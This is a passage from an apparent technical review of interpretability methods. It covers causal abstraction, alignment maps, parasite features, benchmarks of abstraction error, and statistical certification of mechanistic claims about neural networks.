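Sparse-autoencoder features raise a further difficulty because the dictionary can vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random seeds among these autoencoders' failure modes, along with duplicated features and features that split into several. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations give different directions for one concept, raising "the" feature changes the activations differently with each. The effect might still be well defined, just as different drugs can lower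 blood pressure with largely the same benefit. To find out, researchers would have to raise the matching feature from several autoencoders by comparable amounts and compare the model's behavior in varied contexts. Clear feature labels aren't enough, because two features can respond to the same texts and still have directions that affect later layers differently.

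## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Most of the alignment maps discussed so far were linear, so they could rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that a map of unlimited complexity can align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task. If such maps are allowed, a perfect interchange score is no evidence about how the network works.

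### How the map does the work

The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences or digital images can, and that the network performs the task correctly. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables, with at least one number to spare in each layer. These assumptions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision.

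Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and outputs whether they are equal. The proposed algorithm stores p and then compares it with q. The map begins by giving each of the four natural activations two coordinates, either of which is enough to identify the input:

| Input (p, q) | Network's output | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | equal | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | unequal | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | unequal | (3, 3) |
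| (1, 1) | equal | (4, 4) |

Let the first coordinate stand for p. Copying it from the third input into the first gives (3, 1), which no input produces. In the algorithm, p is now 1 and q is still 0, so the output should be "unequal". The map has to turn (3, 1) back into some activation, and we are free to choose any unused one for which the network outputs "unequal". Choosing an unused activation with the required output for each of the 12 mixed pairs gives a perfect score.

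There are always enough unused activations. If an activation clearly leads to one output, so do all those close enough to it, which gives uncountably many to choose from for only countably many interventions. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The network doesn't need to store p separately, because the map works as a lookup table. Changing the table's entries would align the same network with a different algorithm. For example, (2, 1) should give "equal" if the first coordinate stands for p, but "unequal" if it stands for whether the two bits match. The network's own ability matters only when the source and base are the same input, because the activation then doesn't change.

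### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations but still have an inverse.

The first experiment used a small network that judges whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as if the separate equalities were no longer available there. When the maps were reversible networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

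They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet the maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, and could also align the two smallest models with the algorithm after training, though less accurately. An untrained model can't complete the sentence correctly by itself. But copying between two different sentences creates a new activation, and a suitable map can make it one that leads to the right name.

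As training went on, simpler maps were enough. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, even though the largest model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

The maps had limits in practice. In the equality task, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that stores w. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, since the activations seem to contain w. In the names task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data.

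### Why not allow only linear maps?

Linear maps can't align every algorithm with every network, but they can miss concepts that a network uses. Csordás and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The direction of the activation stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the symbol's place in the sequence. If a symbol in first place adds 1 along its own direction and a symbol in second place adds 0.1, the sequences aa, ab, ba and bb have the activations (1.1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1). These four points lie on one line, so no linear map can copy the first symbol without also copying the second. A nonlinear map can, by representing the first symbol as the half of the line the activation is in and the second as where it is within that half.

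Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss concepts that a network represents nonlinearly, but with unrestricted maps they can find concepts that aren't there, and no principle determines how much complexity to allow in between. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. That makes linear maps a reasonable first choice, although researchers who mostly search with linear maps would be unlikely to find a nonlinear representation.

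*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that linear maps can also find concepts that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, but it has no effect on the verb. The verb is plural if n is positive and singular if n is negative. All the subjects are singular, with n = −1. A linear alignment map can turn (g, n) into (g, n − 2g). Copying the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the coordinates from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). Converting them back gives n = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Copying in the other direction gives n = −5, and the verb stays singular. The network therefore seems to follow the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

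In this example, copying between two sentences about women would expose the mistake, because the verb stays singular. That check doesn't help if the network already gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues show this with two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of the sums right. The proposed variable is whether the units digits carry a 1. For 27 + 64, switching off the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates found it.

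The model doesn't seem to use those two coordinates to carry digits. One diagonal separated sums with and without a carry, but moving along the other changed the answer by 10. In the same kind of map trained on subject-verb agreement, by contrast, moving along the direction that separated the sentences also changed the verb. Removing the two coordinates for addition lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, but this small drop isn't conclusive because models can compensate for missing parts.

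Such features may also escape a check for off-distribution activations, because the resulting activation can be one that the model reaches on other inputs.

### Several explanations of one network

Even a tiny network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

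One search began with circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its output when everything else is removed. It found 85 perfect circuits. On average, each allowed about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The other search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to neurons.

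The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

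These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible, even though a network can carry the same value in several places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where a network represents each variable. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile than two placements of one algorithm. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so only 16 pairs of base and source can test any one variable.

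Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. They compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Explanations of a network may not be equivalent in this way, since two of them can make the same predictions for every intervention tried so far and different predictions for the next.

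### Implementation and explanation

The theorem revives an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in different ways that almost any object computes almost anything if computing requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Suppose a rock passes through three physical states. If we call the first and third "A" and the second "B", then by that standard the rock has run a program that goes from A to B and back. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also have a separate physical part for each part of the computation, and must be set up to behave correctly even in situations that don't occur.

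This excludes the rock, but an unrestricted alignment map meets both demands for a network by giving each variable its own coordinates and producing the right output after every permitted intervention. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem applies to fewer objects, though, because the network must already give the right outputs and keep different inputs distinct.

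They accept the result but still defend a minimal notion of implementation. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. A researcher with a suitable map can set each variable of the algorithm separately and get the predicted result. That is about as much as one can ask if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

One of their examples shows what this notion allows. A circuit computes whether w = x, but this result has no effect on the final answer, which the circuit computes separately from all four inputs. The circuit never computes whether y = z, but we can recover it by checking whether the first result matches the answer. After this change of variables, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that computes both equalities and compares them. Setting "w = x" to true in that algorithm then requires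 changing how the circuit calculates its answer, as well as setting the first result.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that this doesn't feel like a real implementation because we usually expect a good explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If we explain this by saying that the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the judgements, we expect the child to manage with arrows too. If the child can't, our explanation was wrong or too broad. They suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict such cases if the map uses representations native to the system.

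This is a good answer to the theorem, because a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. Such a test can expose a flawed map, as it did when maps that scored perfectly on familiar names failed on unfamiliar ones. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the same maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names. Generalisation also doesn't rule out parasite features. The map in the example of men and women works for any new pair with one sentence of each kind, and the addition map also worked on sums it hadn't seen in training.

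Limits on the complexity of the map would help with lookup tables too. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers that predict a concept from activations, and proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how complex it has to be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on a standard. Testing a type of map on an untrained network is a useful minimum check, because if it scores 100% there, the same score on a trained network isn't evidence about that network. Linear maps do better on this check in the names task, where their accuracy rose with the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so some of their accuracy may have come from the maps themselves.

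### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid having to choose an algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's. Their score, congruity, is 1 if neither the variant nor the other network is consistently closer, and 0 if the variant always is.

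They tested it on networks that judge whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They built 100 networks for each of six methods, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method, averaged .43 between different sorting methods, and was only .01 between sorting and counting. Networks with almost the same outputs can therefore have measurably different internal processes.

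On the names task, average congruity was .73 within the Pythia family, .92 within the GPT-2 family, and .13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, though two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

Congruity can't show which algorithm two networks share. Sun and Toneva need to know which parts of a network matter before they can make variants, and for the language models they took this from earlier circuit studies. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the result. They also measure similarity with linear transformations, which leaves open which maps should be allowed.

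### Effects found and effects arranged

Causal feature learning also groups states by their effects, but it gives much less freedom to the researcher, who has to accept whatever effect each micro-state has. With an unrestricted alignment map, the researcher can look at the effects before deciding which activation counts as the result of an intervention. Sofia did much the same when she accepted Omar's action as an intervention on B only after seeing that the result matched her prediction.

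The freedom comes from testing intermediate variables. In the network that compares two bits, the causal partition of the activations has only two cells, one for each output. It has no cell for p = 1, which leads to "equal" or "unequal" depending on q. To test p, we need to define what it means to change p while keeping q fixed, and the alignment map provides that definition. A parasite feature combines two kinds of grouping that Englberger and Dhami distinguish. It groups activations by what caused them, such as the sex of the subject, and then attaches an effect that the network never connects with that cause.

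The methods also test different interventions:

| Method | What researchers change | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| causal feature learning | whole micro-states | states unlike those in the sample |
| interchange with a linear map | a concept's coordinates, copied from another input | coordinate values that no tested input produces |
| interchange with an unrestricted map | the same, but the map can choose activations that give the right output | other activations that could equally represent the same combination |
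| circuit search | which parts of the network remain | setting a concept to another value |
| congruity | parts outside the circuit | setting a concept to another value |

Interchange interventions therefore cover only some realisations of a concept. In the two-bit example, first coordinates of 3 and 4 both stand for p = 1. A first coordinate of 3.5 would naturally count as another realisation, but the construction doesn't specify what the network should do there. The effect of p is well-defined only for the coordinate values the four inputs produce.

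Researchers could test this by taking two inputs with the same value of a concept, averaging their concept coordinates, and copying the average into a third input. If the map has found a variable with a determinate effect over that range, the output should be the same as when the coordinates of either original input are copied in. If the map works as a lookup table, the outputs would match only by chance.

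## Tests that tell valid macro-descriptions from invalid ones

A wrong macro-description can agree with the detailed system on most interventions. Researchers therefore need to know which measure of error will expose such mistakes and how many interventions to test.

### Worst-case and average error

Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction requires perfect agreement between the two models. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, they and Frederick Eberhardt measure the disagreement instead. Let i be a micro-intervention and ω(i) the matching macro-intervention. The error is

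error(i) = D(macro-model's prediction under ω(i), τ(micro-model's result under i)),

where D is a distance between macro-states. The macro-model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if, under the best matching of the two models' noise, the error never exceeds α for any permitted intervention or noise setting. A tolerance of zero gives τ-abstraction again.

The distance depends on what researchers care about. For example, someone interested only in income can give height no weight, so a model that predicts both may have no error even if it gets every height wrong.

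A worst-case error can come from a realisation that nobody would ever produce. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, which a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do. They therefore also define an average error, which averages over the realisations of each macro-intervention, weighted by how likely each is to be used, and then takes the worst case over macro-interventions.

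Suppose a macro-value has two realisations, and the macro-model assigns the effect a probability of .1 for both. Realisation A occurs 99% of the time and gives .1, but B gives .9. The average error is .99 × 0 + .01 × .8 = .008, while the worst-case error is .8. A model that is wrong by .008 for both realisations has the same average error, but it is much safer for someone whose equipment produces B. The paper also defines the probability of an error above some chosen size, which distinguishes the two models. For errors above .5, it is .01 for the first model and zero for the second.

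As with total cholesterol, an average over realisations is useful only if they actually occur in the assumed proportions. Otherwise, the worst case matters more.

Small errors can also grow when we coarse-grain. A detailed model that predicts .595 volt instead of .605 is off by only .01 volt, but if the threshold for the bit is .6 volt, the model gets the bit wrong. So a bound on the error of a detailed model doesn't by itself bound the error of a macro-model built from it.

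### Ten systems with known explanations

To find out which measures work, researchers need descriptions that they already know to be right or wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, published in July 2026, Méloux, Pimentel, Portet and Peyrard assembled ten simulated systems with accepted macro-descriptions and then deliberately broke each pairing in one or more ways. Five of the systems show the range:

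| Detailed system | Macro-description | One way of breaking the match |
|---|---|---|
| 128 gas particles | a law relating pressure, volume and temperature | raise the density until the ideal gas law fails |
| 1,000 diffusing particles | the heat equation | set the equation's diffusion rate to zero |
| voltages in a transistor circuit | logic gates that add two bits | replace "exactly one" with "at least one" |
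| transistors of the MOS 6502 processor | its logic gates or its instructions | fix one bit of a register at 0 |
| a transformer compiled from a program | the program, which ranks the items in a list | reverse the ranking |

The others are a predator–prey model, a second model of heat flow, a magnet, a gene network and a logic circuit. The transformer is useful because a compiler translated a known program into its weights, so we know which algorithm it runs.

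The researchers tried over thirty measures on these pairs. Some compare ordinary outputs, the sensitivity of outputs to each input, or the results of interventions, while others measure shared information. After rescaling scores from 0 to 1, they counted a measure as successful if valid descriptions scored at most .10 and broken ones at least .15. Only measures based on causal abstraction separated the two reliably. Some of the information-based measures gave high errors even for valid descriptions.

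The researchers set the two thresholds using the benchmark's own scores, so results might be less clear-cut on new systems. But measures that compare only outputs are weak whatever the thresholds, because two different mechanisms can produce identical outputs.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that performed best is the researchers' own Causal Abstraction Error, an average error calculated in five steps:

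1. Choose at random how many macrovariables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Draw a realisation of each chosen macro-value at random, and set the microvariables to it.
3. In some trials, also disturb the microvariables that the explanation treats as irrelevant, for example by adding noise to them. Change nothing in the macro-model.
4. Run both models, and coarse-grain the micro-model's result.
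5. Measure the distance between the two results, and average it over all trials.

Earlier measures of this kind left out the third step, so they didn't test the researcher's judgment about which variables matter. Disturbing a variable that the explanation correctly omits won't change the coarse-grained result. If the result does change, the error rises.

In another version, researchers start with random micro-interventions and work out which macro-values they produce. If the error is zero in one version, it is zero in the other, but one may expose a mistake sooner. When the researchers reversed the rule in the macro-model of the gene network, starting from macro-values gave a higher error than starting from micro-interventions, because it covered states that the usual inputs rarely produce.

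The score also shows how well an approximate law works under different conditions. The ideal gas law has an error of .023 when predicting pressure in a thin gas, and the error rises towards 1 as the gas gets denser. The Van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, stays accurate up to higher densities before it also fails. The paper calls this equation marginally more faithful in most conditions even for a thin gas, but its figures show this only for predicting pressure (.014). The equation does worse than the ideal gas law at predicting volume (.052 against .040) and temperature (.044 against .028). Each figure comes from only ten samples, so these differences may be noise.

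### Six hidden failures

The researchers also built six small models to test for specific mistakes. Each pairs a valid explanation with an invalid one that gives the same results in ordinary use.

| Mistake in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal Abstraction Error without step 3 | Full Causal Abstraction Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores a resource that affects the prey population | missed | missed | caught |
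| ignores a backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| gives an intermediate variable the wrong value, then compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| treats a side effect as a cause of the output | caught | caught | caught |
| has the wrong rule for a state that inputs never produce | caught | caught | caught |
| treats a cause of the output as a side effect | missed | caught | caught |

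The backup path shows why step 3 matters. The output is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of a and b is 1. Normally a and b are equal, so the explanation "the output copies m" predicts the output correctly. Setting a to 1 while b stays 0 makes the output 1 even when m is 0, but a test that doesn't intervene on a or b can't detect this.

Interchange accuracy can miss a wrong intermediate value because the test copies each model's own value from a source input. For example, the detailed system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a broken explanation computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. With a source input of x = 3, the test copies m = 6 in the system and m = 9 in the explanation, and both output 9. Setting m to 6 in both reveals the mistake, because the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

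Surprisingly, interchange accuracy misses the mistake in the last row, even though copying m from another input should change the system's output but not the explanation's. It also detects the wrong rule for the unreached state, which is surprising because copying naturally occurring values never produces that state. Both results probably depend on how the benchmark performs interchanges, so they are weaker evidence about interchange accuracy in general.

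### How many interventions are enough?

For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the broken description from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisier. These tests compared many scores for the broken description with many for the valid one. A researcher with only one candidate description has no valid version to compare it with, so they must decide whether its error is small enough.

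The number needed depends mainly on how often the mistake shows. If a wrong explanation disagrees with the system on a fraction p of interventions, n independent interventions all miss the mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need

n ≥ ln(.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Fraction of interventions on which the mistake shows | Interventions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 30 interventions |
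|---|---|---|
| .1 | 29 | 96% |
| .01 | 299 | 26% |
| .001 | 2,995 | 3% |

Thirty interventions are thus enough to catch a mistake that shows up one time in ten, but will probably miss one that shows up one time in a hundred. The same pattern held in compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 items. The wrong explanation being tested fails only when the first item is the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of interventions needed to catch it rose roughly in proportion to list length.

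The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, which is encouraging for large models. But p depends on how researchers choose the interventions, so a mistake that affects one prompt in a million in their sample might affect every prompt from a particular user.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The researchers supplied the coarse-graining map for every system by hand. The Causal Abstraction Error evaluates a given map, and the researchers acknowledge that a contrived one can still pass. They require each microvariable to belong to at most one macrovariable, disturb the variables left out, and set several macrovariables at once. These precautions make contrived maps harder to construct, but they don't rule out the lookup tables of the nonlinear representation theorem.

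All the macro-models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a measure can match the noise in one model with the noise in another. A measure would need to do this for the component that outputs a 1 on heads at one voltage and on tails at another.

In most of the ten systems, the explanation leaves no variables to disturb, so step 3 does nothing. According to one appendix, the logic circuit and the gene network are exceptions, but according to another, the logic circuit has no such variables either. The evidence for this step therefore comes mostly from the small models with the ignored resource and the backup path.

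Disturbing variables at random can also make a valid explanation look worse. In the test with the unreached state, random disturbances sometimes pushed the valid system into that state, which made the two explanations harder to tell apart. Similarly, random noise in a neural network may produce off-distribution activations and activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. Replacing the ignored activations with values from other inputs would be a milder test, though it could miss a pathway that matters only in unusual conditions.

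### Guarantees that survive early stopping

Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of trials in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every trial. With 95% probability, *all* the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

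The guarantee applies to the mean of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. The simplest version, after n trials with a total error probability δ, extends the interval on each side of the observed mean by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

The δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most δ. After 2,000 trials with δ = .05, the margin is .070, compared with .030 for the same type of interval with a fixed number of trials.

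A second version of the interval, usually much narrower, is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the mean. If a value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore excludes every value against which the gambler has reached that multiple. When the scores vary little, it excludes wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this version typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials.

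One experiment used a network trained on handwritten digits. Asiaee kept only the 256 units with the most variable activity out of 512 in one layer, and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original under interventions. Each trial replaced some of the retained units' values with their values on another image:

| Chance of replacing each unit | Trials in which the networks agreed | Result |
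|---|---|---|
| .1 | 99.0% | at least 90% agreement certified after 64 trials |
| .5 | 68.9% | 90% agreement not certified |

The networks are the same in both rows, so a certificate that leaves out the distribution of interventions is incomplete, just as a claim about setting total cholesterol is incomplete if it leaves out how the total is set.

Asiaee also tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Restoring 13 heads to their normal activations recovered an average of 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and 357 trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4%, but certifying the same 95% threshold took 840 trials. The score is capped at 100%, so it can't reveal inflated effects like those Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

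Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the mean still refers to the original distribution. This gave no clear advantage in Asiaee's tests. Sampling based on past failures took a median of 118 trials to show that a poor abstraction scored below 70%, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling, and 3,800 trials to certify a good one, compared with 1,217.

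As Asiaee points out, the certificate doesn't show that the metric or the abstraction is the right one. Because the guarantee is about a mean, an abstraction with a certified score of 95% can still fail on every input of some rare kind.

### The minimum cost of a certificate

Some claims cost much more to certify than others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove that any method that is sure to certify a true claim eventually, with an error probability of at most α, needs on average at least

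ln(1/α) / D*

trials. D* measures how much information each trial gives, under the best choice of trials, for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false.

For the claim that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time, D* depends only on the true success rate. At α = .05, the minimum is about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, but about 5,200 if it is 91%, because the number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%. One of Asiaee's reduced networks agreed with the original in 98.4% of trials, and certifying that its agreement rate exceeded 95% took 342 trials, about twice the minimum for that threshold.

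If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues construct two small networks, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Checks available now

Before seeing results, researchers can decide how complex the alignment map may be, which distribution of interventions to use and how to score the match. They can also run the same search on an untrained network to see how much of the score comes from the map. If they examine many candidates and report the best, they have to correct for the search. With 100 candidate circuits, Asiaee's simplest correction lowers the error probability allowed for each from .05 to .0005.

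Accuracy on new examples of the usual kind is a poor substitute for testing interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks trained on images in which the ink colour always matched whether a digit was at least 5. The networks learned to use the colour, so they made no errors on new images with the same match but disagreed with the shape-based explanation on half of the interventions that changed one variable. When one digit in ten had the other colour, the error on interventions fell to 3% with enough data.

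Researchers should also check where the failures behind an average score occur. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. At one location, an alignment for the final answer had an interchange accuracy of about .78. They linked pairs of inputs for which the interchange worked in both directions, then looked for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. The inputs split by whether "A and B" was true. Interchanges worked well within each group but often failed between groups.

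We would expect this if the location stored only C. Copying C gives the wrong answer when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs, which happens with probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about .19. The expected accuracy is then .81, close to the observed value. The failures were systematic and showed which variable the explanation lacked. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict a new input's group, which tests whether the division holds beyond the original sample.

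Researchers can check for ambiguity by setting a concept to the same value using several source inputs and comparing the effects, reporting the largest difference as well as the average. They can repeat the test after disturbing the parts of the network that the explanation ignores, and look for units that become active only under intervention.

An explanation may also depend on the dataset used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovered circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The method repeats the search on random subsets of the dataset and leaves components undecided if they are not consistently included or excluded. The guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, so the circuit still needs to be tested with interventions.

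These checks are already practical for some claims about language models. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests, along with how much testing they expected each claim to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of these needed an amount of testing within the predicted range. The claims were narrow. For example, one kind of claim was that a set of at most two attention heads carries the answer in more than a stated share of interventions. The number of heads needed can depend on both the required share and the training run. At a required share of 90%, GPT-2 Small needs three heads for the names task, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, need two. At 95%, some of those five also need three.
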